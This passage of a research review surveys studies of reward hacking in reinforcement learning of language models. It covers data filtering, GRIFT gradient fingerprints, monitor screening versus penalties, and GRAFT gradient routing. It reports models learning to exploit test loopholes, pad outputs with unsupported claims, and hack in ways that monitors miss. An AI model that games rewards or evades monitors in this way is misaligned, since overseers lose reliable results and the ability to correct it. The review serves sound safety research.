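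Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. They fine-tuned several models on this set and then trained them with GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to hack when trained with GRPO alone, but when it was first fine-tuned on the contaminated set, it hacked on 96% of problems in the final evaluation. When they removed the hacked examples before fine-tuning and repeated the GRPO run, hacking stayed near zero. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy they tried.

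The loophole was still open during that run, so the filter worked by keeping the model from trying it. GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples. If each answer has probability h of being a hack, a group of eight answers contains at least one hack with probability 1 − (1 − h)⁸. That is about one group in 13 for h = 1% and one in 1,250 for h = 0.01%.

A clean training set doesn't guarantee that h stays this small. Two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues tested learned to hack during GRPO without any prior fine-tuning. The filter also relied on an exact check of every solution, which most tasks don't have. A filter that misses some hacks may still help, but not always. In sets of 2,000 examples, hacking began later when 5% of the examples were hacks than when 10% or 20% were. At 5%, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% hacking, compared with roughly half at 10% and 20%. Llama-3.2-3B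 reached about 80% in all three cases, so for that model a partial filter would only have delayed the hacking.

### Honest answers that teach hacking

A filter that removes every hacked solution can still leave training data that increases hacking. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, had GPT-4o-mini solve programming problems under a prompt that encouraged hacking. They kept only the honest solutions and trained models on 146 of them, without the encouraging prompt. This training increased hacking in GPT-4o. It reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with, but every model hacked more than it did after training with the prompt.

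Mislabelled examples probably don't explain this. Azarbal and colleagues read many of the solutions themselves, removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, and saw the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. The reasoning in the solutions is a more likely cause. In half of them it mentioned a test case, and in 32% it included a stated intention to pass the tests. Training a model to imitate these solutions reinforces the focus on tests along with the honest code. Training on the code without the reasoning would test this explanation, but Azarbal and colleagues had not yet done so.

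The mismatch between prompts also matters. Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation prompting, which uses a prompt that encourages hacking during training and removes it afterwards. Their model hacked almost constantly with the prompt and hardly at all without it, though it solved fewer puzzles than after data filtering. In Countdown-Code, the clean examples came from a model that had not been asked to hack, which may be why an outcome filter was enough there.

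### Filtering by gradient

If the text of an answer doesn't reveal a hack, the way the answer would change the model might. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, build a filter on this idea, called GRIFT. It works in four steps:

1. Choose the five layers in which the model's internal representations change most, and add a small set of trainable parameters to each.
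2. For every answer, compute the gradient of its log-probability with respect to these parameters.
3. Compress the gradient with a fixed random projection and scale it to length one, so that only its direction matters. The result is the answer's fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters, and read the 16 answers nearest the centre of each to decide which cluster contains the hacks.

If d_h and d_c are a fingerprint's squared distances from the hacked and the clean centre, its score is

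S = exp(−d_h) / (exp(−d_h) + exp(−d_c))

A fingerprint with d_h = 0.5 and d_c = 1.5 scores 0.73, so GRIFT would treat the answer as a probable hack.

In the mathematics and code experiments, each prompt contained a disguised clue to the solution. An answer counted as a hack if the model succeeded with the true clue and failed when a false one replaced it. On multiple-choice logic questions, a hack was a correct choice with reasoning that GPT-5 judged unsound. GRIFT detected hacks on code and logic with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of around 80%. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see whether the model already has its answer, scored about 60%. A language model that read the text scored about 10% on code and 40% on logic.

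Wang and colleagues then stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, sampled new answers, and fine-tuned the model on a subset of the accepted ones. The table gives the fine-tuned model's accuracy. For mathematics and code, answers counted towards accuracy only if they remained correct when the clue changed.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before filtering | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
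| More reinforcement learning, no filter | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Random subset of accepted answers | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Subset chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Subset chosen by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without clues | 48.4% | 36.5% | n/a |

GRIFT closed 37% of the gap between the checkpoint and training without clues in mathematics, and 22% in code. It is a useful repair but doesn't replace a sound environment, since 12% of the mathematics answers it kept still failed the test in which the clue is changed. It also has to run early, because sorting answers into two clusters works poorly once more than 90% of them are hacks.

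### Screening against penalties

The training data keep changing during reinforcement learning, so the monitor has to act on every batch. Wong and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. Screening excludes flagged answers from the group's average and from the gradient. A penalty keeps them in the group but subtracts 3 points from their reward, the same amount that correct code earns. Code that runs also earns 0.5 points, whether or not it is correct.

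The first screening experiment used a perfect monitor, which removed every hack from every update. The model still learned to hack in four of ten runs. An answer counted as a hack only if it used the loophole and was also wrong, so answers that attempted the loophole but contained correct code stayed in the training data and earned full reward.

A small example shows how this can make attempts more common. Suppose four of eight answers contain an attempt, and an attempt has no effect on whether the code is right. One of the four is right, as is one of the other four. The three wrong answers with an attempt pass the test, so they are hacks. GRPO gives these weights:

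| Answers | Screening | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 right, with an attempt | +1.22 | +1.73 |
| 3 hacks | 0 each | −0.58 each |
| 1 right, without an attempt | +1.22 | +1.73 |
| 3 wrong, without an attempt | −0.82 each | −0.58 each |
| Total for the four answers with an attempt | +1.22 | 0 |

Screening removes only the attempts that accompany wrong code, so the remaining ones look unusually accurate. The model therefore learns to make attempts, which become hacks whenever its code is wrong. The penalty lowers the reward for a hack to the level of an ordinary failure, so attempts gain nothing overall.

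*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier and smaller comparison by the same researchers, showed signs of this failure. With three runs of 200 steps each, perfect screening let hacking rise only to 0.9%, while a perfect penalty kept it at about zero. The later study used ten runs of 400 steps, which probably explains why the failure looked much worse there.

Realistic monitors did worse than perfect ones under penalties too. When Wong and colleagues penalised answers flagged by a probe or a judge model, most runs still learned to hack. Monitors that made random errors and were 70% or 90% accurate did as well as or better than the realistic monitors, even when the realistic ones were at least as accurate before training. As with task verifiers, errors that the model can learn to cause do more harm than random ones.

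For random errors, the reward shows how accurate a monitor has to be. Let a be its accuracy and s the share of problems the model solves honestly. If all the code runs, the average rewards are

hacking: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 3s + 0.5 − 3 · (1 − a)

Honesty earns more reward than hacking when a > 1 − s/2, where a is the monitor's accuracy and s is the solve rate. The monitor must be right more than 82.5% of the time at a solve rate of 35%, and more than 90% of the time at 20%. Easier problems should therefore require a less accurate monitor, and they did reduce hacking. Without any monitor, all runs on the hardest problems learned to hack, compared with 60% on the easiest.

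In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues reduced a hack's reward from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, so a hack still received a higher reward than a failed answer, which got 0. In a group that contains only hacks and failures, GRPO's scaling gives the hacks the same weight as they would have without a penalty. A hack's weight turns negative only when the group's average reward exceeds the hack's own, which requires enough honest successes. The penalties nevertheless brought hacking below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. However, Khalifa and colleagues had an exact detector, because every hack in their environment left a trace that a simple program could find.

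With an imperfect monitor, a penalty can also be too strong. When Wong and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the probe's score and set its maximum at twice the reward for correct code, the monitor became the main source of reward, and 40% of runs collapsed, producing answers that were almost never correct. Screening answers with the probe avoided this pressure, and the model did not learn to lower the probe's scores. But hacks the probe missed from the start still earned full reward and became more common. When the monitor was a judge model, screening worked no better than penalties.

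False alarms do less harm when flagged answers are screened out than when they are penalised, because dropping a good answer wastes data, while penalising it teaches the model to avoid it. In *Steering RL Training*, penalties from inaccurate monitors harmed coding ability more than screening by the same monitors did. Wong and colleagues relied on this difference in a medical-chat environment, where the unwanted behaviour was agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. They screened answers with a very sensitive probe, which had flagged 75% of bad answers and 48% of acceptable ones in earlier tests. Together with easier questions, this screening lowered the rate of such agreement by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward, and reduced medical accuracy by about one point.

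### Biographies with too many claims

Wong and colleagues' third environment concerns unsupported claims. The model writes a one-paragraph biography of a well-known person. One program extracts the claims and another compares them with the start of the person's Wikipedia article. The reward adds three scores between 0 and 1. Correctness is the share of claims that the article supports, detail is the number of claims divided by 15, and quality is a judge's rating. A further term discourages overly simple sentences. The reward is flawed because it gives detail twice the weight of correctness or quality.

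| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Detail counts double, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Basic judge, penalty | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge, penalty | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Basic probe, penalty | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Improved probe, screening | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

Multiplying the averages gives a rough count of claims per biography. The untrained model made four or five, of which about one was supported. The model trained with detail counting double made about 14, of which one or two were supported. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, since the checker was given only the beginning of each article, but most of the added detail had no basis in that text.

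The improved judge was a more capable model with a lower threshold for flagging, and the training set contained easier names. This judge eliminated the padded biographies, but only with both the stronger model and the lower threshold. The improved probe reduced their share by only nine percentage points. It had caught 68% of bad biographies in tests beforehand, but caught only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking became more common.

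Even the best monitor was much less effective than a better reward. Training with equal weights and no monitor gave a correctness of 0.49, compared with 0.32 for the improved judge. The overall score would not have revealed the problem. Scored with equal weights, the padded biographies averaged 1.46, above the 1.25 for those from the improved judge's model, because their extra detail outweighed their loss of correctness.

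### Why data filtering worked and screening failed

Khalifa and colleagues' success is compatible with Wong and colleagues' failure because the two filters were applied to different material. Khalifa and colleagues filtered a fixed dataset, leaving mostly ordinary solutions, so the model began reinforcement learning with little tendency to use the loophole. Wong and colleagues screened answers that the model generated during reinforcement learning, and their screen left in attempts to use the loophole. Because these attempts earned reward, each batch contained more of them than the last.

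The loopholes also differed in how easily a model found them. Before training, Wong and colleagues' model used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of its answers. With 256 answers per step, that is about one every four steps, and without a monitor every run on the standard problems went on to hack. A clean start was therefore not enough in that environment, though it was enough for most models in Countdown-Code. Data filtering keeps a model from learning to hack from examples, but it can't stop the model from discovering hacks during reinforcement learning. A developer who expects the model to find the loophole also needs an intervention during training, and its labels should cover attempts as well as successful hacks.

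### Redirecting flagged answers with GRAFT

Penalties can reward a model for escaping the monitor, and screening leaves missed hacks with their full reward. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, propose letting the model learn the flagged behaviour in a part that they can remove. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two adapters, which are small sets of new parameters in every layer. The retain adapter is meant to hold wanted behaviour and the forget adapter unwanted behaviour. Each training step works as follows:

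1. With both adapters switched on, the model answers prompts from the target environment, and the monitor flags some of the answers.
2. The trainer computes GRPO weights from the unchanged rewards. It subtracts the average of the group's unflagged answers and divides by the standard deviation of the whole group.
3. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, with their gradient doubled.
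4. With only the retain adapter switched on, the model also answers prompts from an anchor environment, ideally one without a loophole. These answers update only the retain adapter.

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. The doubling in step 3 keeps the total push towards flagged behaviour the same as in ordinary training. Without the doubling, the monitor would act as a mild penalty and create an incentive to avoid being flagged.

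Ward and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy task in which a model has to name the colour of a banana. The right answer earns 1 point, and each of four emphatic words wrongly earns another 0.1. The monitor catches "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but misses "indeed". If their four sample answers formed one group, GRAFT would give them these weights:

| Answer | Reward | Flagged | Weight in the retain adapter | Weight in the forget adapter |
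|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | 0 | +0.24 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | −4.52 |

Penalising flagged answers would give "indeed" the highest reward, and the model trained that way used it consistently. Under GRAFT, "actually" and "indeed" receive the same reward, so training doesn't favour the word that the monitor misses. But answers with "indeed" still update the retain adapter, and the algorithm alone doesn't guarantee that deleting the other adapter will stop the model from using the word.

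Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why it might. A model that already earns the extra reward through flagged hacks has little to gain from trying others. If the forget adapter already makes missed hacks likely, each one produces only a small update. And the forget adapter may absorb most of that update because it already contains the relevant features. They have only limited evidence for the second and third reasons.

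They tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, after the same contaminated fine-tuning that Khalifa and colleagues had used. The monitor detected only one kind of hack. With a penalty, the model stopped producing that kind but hacked in other ways on about 26% of problems. A developer relying only on this monitor would have thought the model had stopped hacking. Under GRAFT, the model hacked on up to 38% of problems while both adapters were on, and on 1.6% after the deletion, compared with 4.7% before training. Its solve rate in a version of the task without the loophole rose from 60.2% to 79.2%. (The paper's text gives this gain as roughly 16 points, but its table shows 19.) When flagged answers updated both adapters, the model solved as many problems but still hacked on about 22% of them after the deletion, so the redirection was responsible for the lower hacking rate.

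The experiment with Qwen3-32B used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The training examples were long records of agents doing programming tasks. Half contained hacks, and a simulated monitor had labelled a fifth of the examples with hacks. Ward and colleagues then gave the trained models 99 new tasks with a prompt that asked for hacks. The GRAFT model never hacked, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked on about 30% of tasks. The GRAFT model and the model trained on filtered data solved about the same number of tasks honestly.

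Perfect filtering avoided teaching the model new hacks but didn't remove its existing willingness to hack on request. Ward and colleagues note that removing that willingness isn't necessarily an advantage, because it means disobeying the user. Without the special prompt, GRAFT's benefit was unclear, since most methods produced models that hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks. Each method had only one training run.

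The anchor environment trains the model in the form that users will get. For the 8B model, it consisted of ordinary programming problems. Omitting it made little difference in Countdown-Code, where GRAFT still reached 77.8% with 0.4% hacking. In six toy environments with a much smaller model, however, omitting it reduced performance on the intended task to almost zero in two cases and below the untrained level in a third. An anchor environment without loopholes may be hard to find. In the toy experiments, Ward and colleagues instead used the target environment as the anchor and penalised flagged answers, so those results combine redirection with some penalising.

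GRAFT often performs worse on the intended task than a penalty does. Unflagged answers train both adapters, so some useful skill is lost when the forget adapter is removed. If the model starts hacking on every problem, it produces no honest answers to learn from, and GRAFT can't correct this because it doesn't change the rewards. It also fails when the flagged hacks have too little in common with the missed ones. In one toy environment, swapping the kinds of hack that the monitor caught and missed left the final model hacking about 60% of the time.

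Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties were known to fail, and gave their monitors simple blind spots. They have not tested GRAFT in reinforcement learning with a language model as the monitor, on tasks with several turns, or on models with more than eight billion parameters. They suggest that a developer with more than one monitor could use some for penalties and others for redirection, depending on how likely the model is to learn what each one misses.
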